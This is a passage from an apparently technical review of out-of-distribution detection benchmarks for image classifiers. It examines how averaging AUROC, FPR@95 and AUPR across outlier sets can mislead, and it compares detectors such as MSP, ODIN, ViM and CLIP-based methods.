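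This happened with ARPL+CS, a training method that learns reference points far from the features of all the training classes. With MSP as the detector, it raised the six-set mean AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 78.73% to 81.63%. Nearly all of the 2.90-point gain came from LSUN-R and iSUN, where AUROC rose by 8.6 points on each. The changes on the other four sets, including a 3.6-point fall on SVHN, almost cancelled out. If LSUN-R and iSUN counted as one set, the average gain would be 1.8 points.

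Outlier exposure had a smaller average effect, but the changes on individual sets were larger. The table again uses MSP and CIFAR-100.

| Outlier set | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 83.56 | 93.88 | +10.32 |
| Textures | 78.38 | 87.76 | +9.38 |
| LSUN | 78.21 | 73.66 | −4.55 |
| LSUN-R | 79.60 | 73.10 | −6.50 |
| iSUN | 79.07 | 74.72 | −4.35 |
| Places365 | 73.56 | 74.49 | +0.93 |
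| Mean | 78.73 | 79.60 | +0.87 |

Outlier exposure helped a great deal with digits and textures and hurt with three of the four scene sets, but the means with and without it are similar. The choice of training outliers may explain the uneven results. Wang and colleagues describe using 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images, excluding those showing classes from CIFAR, Places or LSUN, so the network saw few scenes during training.

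An average near 50% can be just as misleading. Scores for SEM, another detector in the same comparison, range from 31.85% on Textures to 83.58% on LSUN, so it responds to the outliers in both sets, but in opposite directions. Its average of 50.86% looks like the result of guessing.

### Six sets or two groups

A single score for each detector in OpenOOD v1.5 could be the average over all six sets or the average of the near and far means. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, these two averages rank ViM and MSP in opposite orders.

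| Detector | Near mean | Far mean | Mean of six sets | Mean of the two group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 74.98 | 81.70 | 79.46 | 78.34 |
| MSP | 80.27 | 77.76 | 78.60 | 79.02 |

Averaging the near and far group means gives each near set twice the weight of each far set. The next table combines the weights with the differences on each set, which come from the separate results that Park and colleagues reprint. The pooled weights are approximate because the number of Tiny ImageNet pictures in the CIFAR-100 test is uncertain.

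| Outlier set | ViM minus MSP | Weight, mean of six | Weight, mean of groups | Weight, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −6.3 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | −4.3 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 8% |
| MNIST | +5.8 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 11% |
| SVHN | +4.7 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 27% |
| Textures | +8.6 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Places365 | −3.3 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 37% |
| Overall difference | | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

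ViM has the higher AUROC when near outliers make up less than about 43% of the total, assuming equal shares within each group. The group averages also hide differences between datasets, since ViM leads by 3.9 points on the far group but trails on Places365.

Averaging also obscures ViM's clear deficit on near outliers and its clear lead on far ones. Adding the two detectors' standard deviations from Zhang and colleagues gives an upper limit on the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. ViM's deficit on the near group is 22 times that limit, and its lead on the far group is 3.7 times. The difference is only about 1.1 times the limit for the six-set mean and 1.0 times for the mean of the group means, which is too small to show which detector is better on either average.

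### Rankings over sixteen pairings

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether any detector keeps its lead when the datasets change. They trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and used these three as outlier sets too, along with CelebA (faces), STL-10 (objects), Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Of the 21 pairings of training and outlier sets, they dropped three that paired a dataset with itself and two with too much class overlap, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of ten classes.

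They compared MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and their own method, POD. For each class, POD averages the squared feature distance from a new image to 20 training images, then uses the smallest average as the unfamiliarity score. In the main test, they had no outliers for tuning the detectors, so they fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and left the image unchanged. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images. The table shows the number of pairings, out of 16, in which the first detector had the higher AUROC, with ties decided by FPR@95.

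| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN above MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis above MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis above ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD above MSP | 13 | 13 |
| POD above Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No detector beat another on all 16 pairings. With all the training images, the Mahalanobis detector did best overall. MSP beat it only when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution set and the outliers came from CIFAR-10 or STL-10, which show objects similar to those in CIFAR-100. With a tenth of the images, ODIN usually beat the Mahalanobis detector. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the latter's covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well.

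With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and a tenth of the training images, the Mahalanobis detector averages 78.2% over five outlier sets and ODIN averages 74.4%, but ODIN scores higher on three of the five. The Mahalanobis detector has the higher average only because of SVHN, where it scores 89.7% and ODIN scores 55.5%. Without SVHN, ODIN averages 79.1% and the Mahalanobis detector averages 75.4%.

A poor result on one outlier set can also hide a detector's advantage on most of the others. With all the training images, ODIN beats MSP on 14 of 16 pairings, but the means over all 16 are almost equal, at 88.5% and 88.4%. Most of this is due to CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where ODIN scores 6.7 points lower than MSP.

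ODIN's SVHN score also depends heavily on its settings. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, Tajwar and colleagues report 81.2% with the fixed settings and 96.2% with the settings that worked best on SVHN itself. In OpenOOD v1.5, which tunes ODIN on Tiny ImageNet images, it scores 74.5%. If ODIN had scored 81.2% on SVHN in Wang and colleagues' table, its six-set mean would have been 79.6%, slightly below the maximum logit's. The papers use different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing one setting on one outlier set could change how the methods rank by average.

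The 16 pairings are less varied than they sound. Six use the faulty resized files of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that came with ODIN. The six with SVHN as the ID set, some of which also use these files, give very similar scores for all four detectors. The general finding has other support, though, because Zhang and colleagues also found no single best method among about 40 on four ID sets.

The two groups explain the lack of a winner differently. Tajwar and colleagues think the task is too broad for one detector to do best everywhere, and they built two toy problems to support this. In the first, the outliers lie far from both classes and from the boundary between them, and MSP's AUROC is 0% while a distance detector's is 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, and MSP's AUROC is 100% while the distance detector's is 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues partly blame inconsistent evaluation,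 but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking also changes between datasets in their own results, where every detector follows the same protocol.

### One threshold or several

The effect of averaging FPR@95 depends on which class is treated as positive, and both conventions remain in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, counts outliers mistaken for ID images, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, counts ID images mistaken for outliers.

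When in-distribution images are the positives, the same threshold applies to every outlier set. The false positive rate on a mixture of outlier sets is therefore the mean of their separate rates, weighted by each set's share of the mixture. The same is true of AUROC.

With outliers as positives, every set has its own threshold. Let D<sub>i</sub>(t) be the share of set i that scores at least t, and G(t) the share of ID images that does. The threshold for set i is the t<sub>i</sub> at which D<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) = 0.95, and FPR@95 is G(t<sub>i</sub>). A mixture instead needs a single threshold t* that satisfies

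$$\sum_i w_i\, D_i(t^*) = 0.95$$

and its FPR@95 is G(t*), which generally differs from the mean of the separate values.

In a made-up example, ID scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for two outlier sets are also Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but their means are 4 for set A and 1 for set B. Both conventions give the same rate for each set alone, but different rates for an equal mixture of the two.

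| Positive class | Set A | Set B | Mean of the two | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 0.9% | 74.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Outliers | 0.9% | 74.1% | 37.5% | 61.1% |

In the second row, catching 95% of the outliers requires a threshold of 2.36 for set A and −0.64 for set B. A user has to choose one threshold before knowing which kind of outlier will appear. A threshold of −0.28 catches 95% of the mixture (almost all of set A and 90% of set B), but it also flags 61% of the ID images. No single threshold catches 95% of each set with a false-alarm rate of 37.5%.

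The threshold needed to catch 95% of outliers can differ widely between outlier sets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MSP in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments wrongly flags 13.7% of ID images when set to catch 95% of SVHN, but 78.4% when set to catch 95% of CelebA. The mean over their five outlier sets is 47.2%, but because each rate uses its own threshold, the five rates alone aren't enough to calculate the rate for a mixture of the sets. The near and far averages of FPR@95 in OpenOOD v1.5 have the same limitation, because Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positives and the threshold therefore depends on the outlier set.

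FPR@95 uses a threshold, and under the convention in *What Information Matters?* the test outliers determine it. The paper describes the measure as independent of the threshold, like AUROC, but that is true only in the sense that the researcher doesn't have to pick a threshold by hand.

### Chance levels in an average AUPR

Averaging AUPR across outlier sets mixes scores with different chance levels. The next table lists the chance level for each of the four far sets, with outliers as positives and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images as negatives, along with the gap between chance and a perfect score.

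| Outlier set | Outliers | Chance AUPR | Room above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Places365 | about 35,200 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A random detector would average 0.61 over these sets, which could look respectable to a reader used to a chance level of 0.50. Going from random to perfect detection on Textures would raise the average by 0.15, but doing so on Places365 would raise it by only 0.05. The smallest dataset therefore has the most influence, whereas the largest would if researchers pooled the images and calculated AUROC.

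Pooling the outlier sets does not give the average AUPR either. Suppose a detector flags 80% of every outlier set and 10% of the 9,000 ID images, giving 900 false alarms. Precision is 83% on Textures and 96% on SVHN, although the detector is equally good at both. Precision on the two sets pooled is 97%, higher than on either one, because the detected outliers add up while the 900 false alarms stay the same.

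### Outlier sets close to 100%

Once a detector scores close to 100% on an outlier set, it has little room to improve there, and the set mainly dilutes differences found elsewhere. If two detectors differ by d points on average over some sets and are equal on the other k of m sets, their means differ by

$$\frac{m-k}{m}\, d$$

For example, suppose two detectors both score 99% on four sets, but on two harder sets the first scores 80% and the second 74%. Their means over all six sets are 92.7% and 90.7%, so the six-point difference on the harder sets shrinks to two. These means are correct for a mixture in which two-thirds of the outliers are easy, but they are poor evidence about the hard outliers, on which the detectors still make most of their errors.

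The experiments by Tajwar and colleagues show a milder version of this effect. With SVHN as the ID set and no tuning on outliers, all four detectors score between 94.8% and 97.0% on every outlier set, and the best and worst differ by at most 1.2 points on any one outlier set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CelebA as the outlier set, they differ by 9.4 points. The Mahalanobis detector leads MSP by an average of 1.9 points over the ten pairings with a CIFAR set as the ID set, but including the six SVHN pairings lowers the average lead to 1.5 points.

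When AUROC is near 100%, a small gain in points can be a large proportional reduction in errors. Subtracting an AUROC from 100% gives the share of pairs in which the detector scores the ID image as more unfamiliar than the outlier. With SVHN as the ID set and LSUN as outliers, the Mahalanobis detector lowers this share from MSP's 5.2% to 4.0%, and with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, from 13.3% to 10.3%. Both are reductions of about 23%, but the second raises an average AUROC by two and a half times as much.

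A perfect AUROC also doesn't show how far apart the scores of ID images and outliers are. It guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the two groups. Two detectors can each add 100% to an average even if one leaves a wide gap between the groups and the other leaves so small a gap that a slightly misplaced threshold causes errors. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) simulated scores from nine imaginary models to show that nearly identical AUROCs can come from very different score distributions.

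## How should results on several outlier sets be summarised?

A results table should give the score on every outlier set, because common summaries of the same scores can rank different detectors first. On one set of published CIFAR-100 results, ODIN has the highest mean, the maximum logit detector has the highest median and the best mean rank, and MSP has the highest minimum score. A significance test over the same six sets shows no reliable difference among the three. Which summary to use depends on what outliers the user expects and how serious it would be to fail on one kind.

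### One table, three winners

The table gives AUROCs from Wang and colleagues for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, with each detector's rank on that outlier set in brackets.

| Outlier set | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 83.56 (3) | 85.21 (2) | 97.47 (1) |
| Textures | 78.38 (2) | 79.33 (1) | 77.05 (3) |
| LSUN, cropped | 78.21 (2) | 77.75 (3) | 90.49 (1) |
| LSUN, resized | 79.60 (2) | 81.63 (1) | 77.59 (3) |
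| iSUN | 79.07 (3) | 81.12 (1) | 79.38 (2) |
| Places365 | 73.56 (1) | 73.48 (2) | 71.96 (3) |
| Mean | 78.73 | 79.75 | 82.32 |
| Median | 78.73 | 80.23 | 78.49 |
| Mean rank | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| Worst set | 73.56 | 73.48 | 71.96 |

The median keeps ODIN's two very high scores from dominating. With six sets, it is the average of the third and fourth highest scores. These are for iSUN and resized LSUN with ODIN, but for iSUN and Textures with the other two detectors, so comparing ODIN's median with theirs means comparing scores on different pairs of sets. The median can also hide a failure. If ODIN's score on Places365 fell to 20%, its median would still be 78.49%.

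Mean ranks don't reflect the size of a lead. ODIN's 12-point lead over the maximum logit on SVHN counts as one rank, as does MSP's 0.08-point lead on Places365. A detector's mean rank also depends on which other detectors are in the table. Wang and colleagues tested the maximum logit together with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. Adding this combination breaks the tie between MSP and ODIN, whose mean ranks become 3.17 and 2.83, although their scores are unchanged.

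The combination with ReAct has the best mean rank of the four (1.83), the highest median (82.12%) and the highest worst score (78.32%), but ODIN's mean is 0.3 points higher. This is probably the clearest case in the data against relying on the mean. ReAct's scores should be treated with some caution, though, because the best cap differs between outlier sets and the researchers chose settings close to the optimum.

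The score on the worst set has a useful interpretation. Because the AUROC on a mixture is a weighted average, it can't be lower than the smallest of the separate AUROCs:

$$\min_{w} \sum_i w_i A_i = \min_i A_i$$

MSP would therefore score at least 73.56% on any mixture of these six sets. This minimum may not hold for other outliers, and it depends on a single set, whose low score may be partly due to pictures of known classes. MSP also leads the maximum logit by only 0.08 points here, less than the 0.3 points by which its AUROC on Places365 varied between networks in OpenOOD v1.5.

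A user who knows roughly what share of the outliers will be of each kind can weight the AUROCs by those shares. If 60% of the outliers are house numbers and 40% are scenes like those in Places365, ODIN has an AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 80.5% for the maximum logit and 79.6% for MSP. If 80% are scenes and 20% are textures, the maximum logit has 74.7%, MSP 74.5% and ODIN 73.0%. But few users know these shares, and a researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can favour almost any detector. It helps to fix the weights beforehand, or to state the range of weights over which a detector leads.

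### Separate means for near and far sets

Reporting near and far means separately helps only when a benchmark has both groups. These six sets would all belong to the far group, because they show digits, textures or scenes. Krumpl and colleagues average first within the near, far and extreme groups and then across the three, and their detector, PRISM, has the highest overall score on CIFAR-100. The next table breaks that score down, using the separate results in the paper's supplement.

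| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Mean of three groups | Mean of near and far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 74.1 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.2 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| MSP | 80.3 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

PRISM leads by a wide margin overall but scores 6.2 points below MSP, the oldest and simplest detector in the comparison, on the near sets. A user worried about unfamiliar animals would therefore have reason to prefer MSP. Without the extreme group, which consists of tissue images and industrial photographs, the relative Mahalanobis detector has a slightly higher average than PRISM.

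PRISM is 10.6 points ahead of MSP on the far sets as a whole but 2.1 points behind it on Places365. Only the full table shows this, but full tables are hard to read. The paper's CIFAR-10 table has 414 numbers, from 23 detectors and 18 columns, and no single column is enough to choose a detector.

### The Friedman test

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Friedman test for comparing more than two methods on several datasets. It asks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would produce if every ordering of the methods were equally likely on each dataset. For J detectors with mean ranks R<sub>j</sub> over n outlier sets, the statistic is

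$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12n}{J(J+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{J} R_j^2 - \frac{J(J+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

With three detectors and six sets, the factor in front is 6 and the term to subtract is 12. The squares of the mean ranks 2.17, 1.67 and 2.17 add up to 12.17, so the statistic is 6 × (12.17 − 12) = 1.0. This is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a value above 5.99 for two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of detectors).

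The value 5.99 is an approximation that works best with many datasets, but with six datasets an exact count is possible. Three detectors can be ranked in six ways on each dataset, which gives 46,656 possible tables of ranks. Of these, 74% have a statistic of 1.0 or more, so the maximum logit's better mean rank is no evidence of a real advantage.

This does not show that the detectors are equally good. Six sets give the test little power, and it discards the size of ODIN's leads. It also assumes that each set provides independent evidence, but four of the six show scenes, and two of those are nearly the same test. If a benchmark contained ten near-copies of each of the six sets, the mean ranks would stay the same but the statistic would rise to 10.0, well past the significance threshold, even though the copies add no new information.

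The same problem affects larger comparisons. Krumpl and colleagues apply the test to 140 units, each a combination of one outlier set, one task and one classifier, and get a statistic of 1,186. PRISM has the best mean rank of the 23 detectors, at 3.04, and the next best has 6.29. But the 140 units come from far fewer datasets. According to the paper's set-up, 72 of the units come from four food-sorting tasks, each with three classifiers and six outlier sets, and Textures appears in 20 units.

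A Friedman test shows only that some difference exists, so the researchers follow it with a Nemenyi test, which gives the smallest significant gap in mean rank. They report a gap of 2.08. The standard formula gives about 2.9 for 23 detectors and 140 units, but PRISM's lead of 3.25 exceeds both. The lead is large enough to be convincing for tasks like these, though the overlap makes the evidence weaker than 140 independent units would provide.

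### More training runs or more outlier sets

The standard deviation over repeated training runs measures how much a score varies between networks, so a small value doesn't indicate whether a detector's lead would hold on a new outlier set. Testing on several outlier sets shows how much the score depends on the outliers.

Suppose the lead of one detector over another has a standard deviation of σ<sub>s</sub> between outlier sets and σ<sub>r</sub> between runs on the same set. If these variations are independent, the standard error of the average lead over n sets and r runs is

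$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n\,r}}$$

More training runs reduce only the part of the standard error that comes from variation between runs. ODIN's lead over the maximum logit averages 2.57 points, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between the six outlier sets. If the lead also varied by one point between runs, its standard error would be about 3.2 points with either five runs or a hundred. ODIN's average lead is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that ODIN does better on outliers in general, even if retraining would reproduce the lead every time on these six sets.

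Genç and colleagues apply Welch's t-test to their five runs per training loss. The test compares two averages without assuming that the two groups of runs vary equally. On the near sets for CIFAR-100, cross-entropy leads prototype loss by 0.99 points, about 5.4 standard errors, so new networks would very probably show the same order. On the far sets, triplet loss leads cross-entropy by only 0.04 points, less than a tenth of a standard error. Both results concern variation between networks on a fixed group of outlier sets.

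The way the classifier was trained is a third source of variation. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 detectors on each of 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained differently. The Friedman test again showed clear differences among the detectors, with a statistic of 468. The units in this test are classifiers, and the researchers averaged the AUROCs over eight outlier sets before ranking, so the test supports conclusions about changes in training rather than changes in outliers.

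They also divided the variance in AUROC among its sources. The outlier category (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34%, and the interaction between classifier and detector for another 21%. A detector's average AUROC over outlier sets for a single classifier does not capture this interaction.

### Scores at graded levels of difficulty

Researchers can sort outlier classes by difficulty and plot the AUROC at each level instead of averaging over ready-made datasets. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They took outlier classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 20,000 classes, after removing the training classes, broader or narrower versions of them, and objects that tend to appear with them.

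For each remaining class y, they estimated a severity, which is the average confidence κ that the classifier and detector together give to a sample of its images:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|C_y|}\sum_{x \in C_y} \kappa(x)$$

C<sub>y</sub> contains 150 images. A high severity means that the detector scores the class as familiar and will have trouble flagging it. The researchers sorted the classes by severity and moved a window of 1,000 classes along the list. They kept eleven of the resulting groups, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10). The AUROC at each level is computed from 50 other images per class, so no image is used both to set the difficulty and to test the detector.

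The curves show differences that an average would hide. Replacing MSP with ODIN on one large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) raised AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10. On some other classifiers, ODIN's advantage over MSP shrank or reversed as difficulty rose. When the detector was fixed, the best classifiers were mostly the same at every level, so a few levels may be enough for choosing a classifier.

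The method's main drawback is that each combination of classifier and detector gets its own outlier groups, so two curves at level 10 can refer to different classes. Galil and colleagues chose this deliberately, because outliers selected to be hard for one detector would give the others an unfair advantage. The height and shape of the curves are informative, but their downward slope is not, because the method sorts the classes by the detector's own confidence and the curves therefore have to fall, apart from sampling error.

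The same procedure could work for a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the outlier set. One could set the severities with the 500 training images per CIFAR-100 class and measure the AUROC on the 100 test images per class. A window of ten classes would give 91 groups, running perhaps from oranges to pickup trucks. The procedure would not work for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to sort.

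Another option is to sort whole classes by meaning. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) assigned individual classes from ImageNet and Places365 to the ID or OOD side according to their similarity to the training set. They tried several assignment methods and found that detectors' measured performance depended on the method.

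### Benchmarks with several kinds of shift

Other benchmarks group outliers by what is unusual about them. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) presents BROAD, which has twelve datasets covering five kinds of shift from ImageNet: new classes, adversarial images (altered to fool a classifier), computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs in which at least two training classes take up much of the picture, such as a dog next to a cat. The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer, and the mean weights the five kinds equally.

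| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two or more classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Maximum logit | 95.3 | 59.7 | 66.1 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| ODIN | 91.7 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 79.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
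| Ensemble of detectors | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Every detector in the table does well on new classes, but their results on the other kinds vary widely. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors are reliable only on the kinds of outlier they were designed for. They propose the ensemble in the last row, which models how several detectors' scores usually combine on ID images and flags images with unusual combinations. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the gain was much smaller. The best version of the ensemble scored 73.9%, compared with 71.9% for the best single detector.

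Like any mean, the one in the last column can hide a poor result on one kind of outlier. The Mahalanobis detector that uses all layers has a higher mean than MSP, although its 26.1% on pictures of several classes is far below chance. The maximum logit scores higher than ODIN on all five kinds, so it would rank above ODIN however the kinds were weighted.

Users of this type of benchmark still have to decide whether a detector should flag corrupted photographs of known classes, which are in-distribution under OpenOOD's label-based definition.

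### What a results table needs

Reporting in 2026 remains uneven. Genç and colleagues give near and far means with standard deviations over five runs, but their full numerical results do not include separate outlier sets. The PRISM paper gives every CIFAR set separately, along with group averages and mean ranks, but its CIFAR tables have no standard deviations. Combining the two approaches would let readers calculate whichever summary suits them. A table that supports this needs:

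- the AUROC on each outlier set, with MSP on the same networks for comparison
- the number of training runs and the standard deviation over them for each set
- the number of images in each outlier set, how the researchers resized them, and whether they removed pictures of known classes
- the outliers used for tuning, and the positive class for FPR@95
- the weights behind any average, and the reason for choosing them

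## Do the CIFAR pairings still separate detectors, and do their rankings hold elsewhere?

Some pairings still separate detectors, but the rankings carry over poorly to ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, detectors built on large pretrained models score above 99% on digits and textures, so those sets barely separate them. The same detectors still make many errors when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are paired with each other. On the near sets, the nearest-neighbour detector ranks first of 19 for CIFAR-10 but fifteenth for ImageNet-1K, while ASH goes from sixteenth to first.

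### Pretrained networks on CIFAR

The standard OpenOOD classifiers are trained only on 50,000 small images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) showed how much pre-training on other data can improve detection. A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached an AUROC of over 96% with CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, compared with about 85% for the best earlier methods. Adding one example image per outlier class raised the AUROC to 98.7%.

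Many later detectors use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and its training brings each picture close to its own caption. It can therefore classify CIFAR images without any training on them, by comparing each image with the class names. MCM, the simplest CLIP detector, applies MSP to these comparisons. NegLabel adds a long list N of "negative" words that describe none of the classes. Written so that a higher score means a more unfamiliar image, its score is

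$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} e^{s(x,n)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \mathrm{ID}} e^{s(x,k)/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{s(x,n)/\tau}}$$

where s(x, n) is the cosine similarity between the image and a word, and τ is a temperature, often 0.01.

Suppose a photograph of a leopard has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat", and its similarities to the other CIFAR-10 names are too low to matter. If "leopard" is on the detector's word list with a similarity of 0.27, S is 0.95. If "leopard" is missing and the closest listed word has a similarity of 0.22, S is 0.12. The detector's success therefore depends on the word list as well as on what CLIP recognises.

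In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose InterNeg, a detector that changes the list in two ways. It picks words far from the average of 16 training images per class, whereas NegLabel picks words far from the class names. During testing, it also converts images it has confidently flagged into artificial words and adds up to 2,000 of them to the list. The table gives its results with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. "Accepted" is the share of outliers that pass as ID, which is FPR@95 with ID images as the positives.

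| Outlier set | CIFAR-10 as ID: AUROC | Accepted | CIFAR-100 as ID: AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR set | 91.81 | 37.3% | 84.19 | 60.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.45 | 10.6% | 86.71 | 65.0% |
| MNIST | 100.00 | 0.0% | 99.97 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 99.97 | 0.1% | 99.41 | 3.2% |
| Textures | 99.57 | 0.4% | 96.84 | 21.2% |
| Places365 | 97.61 | 9.9% | 89.36 | 55.7% |

The near-OOD average is now well below the far-OOD average for both ID sets, so the reversal that MSP shows on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 disappears. Results on Places365 are again more like those on a near-OOD set than those on the digit sets.

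With CLIP, the gap between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10 is 6.6 points, compared with 1.7 for MSP on a ResNet-18. CLIP may recognise Tiny ImageNet's classes more easily, but image quality is another possible cause. This version of CLIP enlarges its input to 224 by 224 pixels. If the Tiny ImageNet images are not first shrunk to 32 by 32, they will be visibly sharper than the CIFAR images, and a detector could use that difference.

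### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

The next table compares four CLIP detectors with two methods that use a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. AdaNeg, like InterNeg, stores information from the test images as it processes them.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-18 | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Outlier exposure, ResNet-18 | 94.82 | 96.00 | 88.30 | 81.41 |
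| MCM, CLIP | 91.92 | 95.54 | 71.00 | 76.00 |
| NegLabel, CLIP | 94.58 | 98.39 | 70.58 | 89.68 |
| AdaNeg, CLIP | 94.78 | 99.26 | 84.60 | 95.25 |
| InterNeg, CLIP | 95.13 | 99.29 | 85.45 | 96.39 |

Pretraining alone does not explain the CIFAR-100 results. MCM and NegLabel use the same CLIP model as InterNeg, but on the near sets they score more than nine points below plain MSP on a small network trained on CIFAR-100. The two detectors that adapt to the test images score about 14 points higher than NegLabel on these sets, but outlier exposure still beats both. The 2021 transformer scores over 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, far above InterNeg's 84.2%, probably in large part because it was fine-tuned on the ID classes.

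An experiment on ImageNet shows the value of the test images more directly. Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.21% for NegLabel over four outlier sets. Their new way of choosing words raises it to 94.56%, and adding the artificial words raises it to 97.43%. Nearly 90% of the gain therefore comes from images that the detector processes during the test.

This makes the scores harder to apply elsewhere. When CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, the detector receives a thousand pictures of each unfamiliar class, so early trucks can help it flag later ones. Earlier images would help less if a user's outliers were rare and all different. InterNeg stayed ahead of AdaNeg on ImageNet as the proportions varied from a hundred outliers per ID image to one outlier per thousand ID images. But that test does not show how either compares with a detector that ignores past images.

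On the far sets for CIFAR-10, AdaNeg and InterNeg differ by 0.03 points of AUROC, too little to choose between them. On the near sets, InterNeg's AUROC is 0.35 points higher, but AdaNeg accepts fewer of the outliers (20.4%, compared with 23.9%). The far sets for CIFAR-100 do separate the two, with AdaNeg accepting 29.4% of the outliers and InterNeg 20.0%.

### Outlier classes in the pretraining data

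CLIP's training images almost certainly included leopards, buses and house numbers. ImageNet-21k has labelled examples of the Tiny ImageNet classes and most CIFAR classes. Whether the benchmarks still test models pretrained on such data with unfamiliar classes depends on what "unfamiliar" means.

One view is that these scores belong in a separate category. OpenOOD bars methods that train on sample outliers from using the test categories. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21k's labels breaks the spirit of that rule, even if its training didn't identify which classes would later serve as outliers. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exempt pretrained models from their protocol of training on ID images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet to avoid this kind of contamination.

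The opposing view relies on OpenOOD's definition of an outlier, which is based on labels. Under that definition, a leopard is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier even if its network saw leopards in pretraining, because the classifier has no correct label for it. Proponents can also argue that people who deploy classifiers can use pretrained networks, so a benchmark that forbids them would underestimate what is achievable. Xu and colleagues similarly say that "zero-shot" describes how a method is trained rather than what CLIP has seen.

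Exposure isn't sufficient for detection. CLIP must have seen many cats and trucks, but InterNeg accepts 60% of CIFAR-10 images as members of CIFAR-100. Labels for the outlier classes may not be necessary. Zhang and colleagues added a simple ImageNet-1K classifier to DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, and it did better than a fully supervised network of the same size on both near and far sets. In the same test, CLIP had a clear advantage only on the far sets.

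Both definitions are reasonable, but they support different predictions. A pretrained model's CIFAR scores are relevant evidence if the outliers in use will be common things such as buses and leopards, but they probably overstate how well it will detect new products or undocumented species. A direct test would be to pretrain two networks on the same collection, removing pictures of the outlier classes for one of them, and compare their AUROCs.

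### From CIFAR to ImageNet

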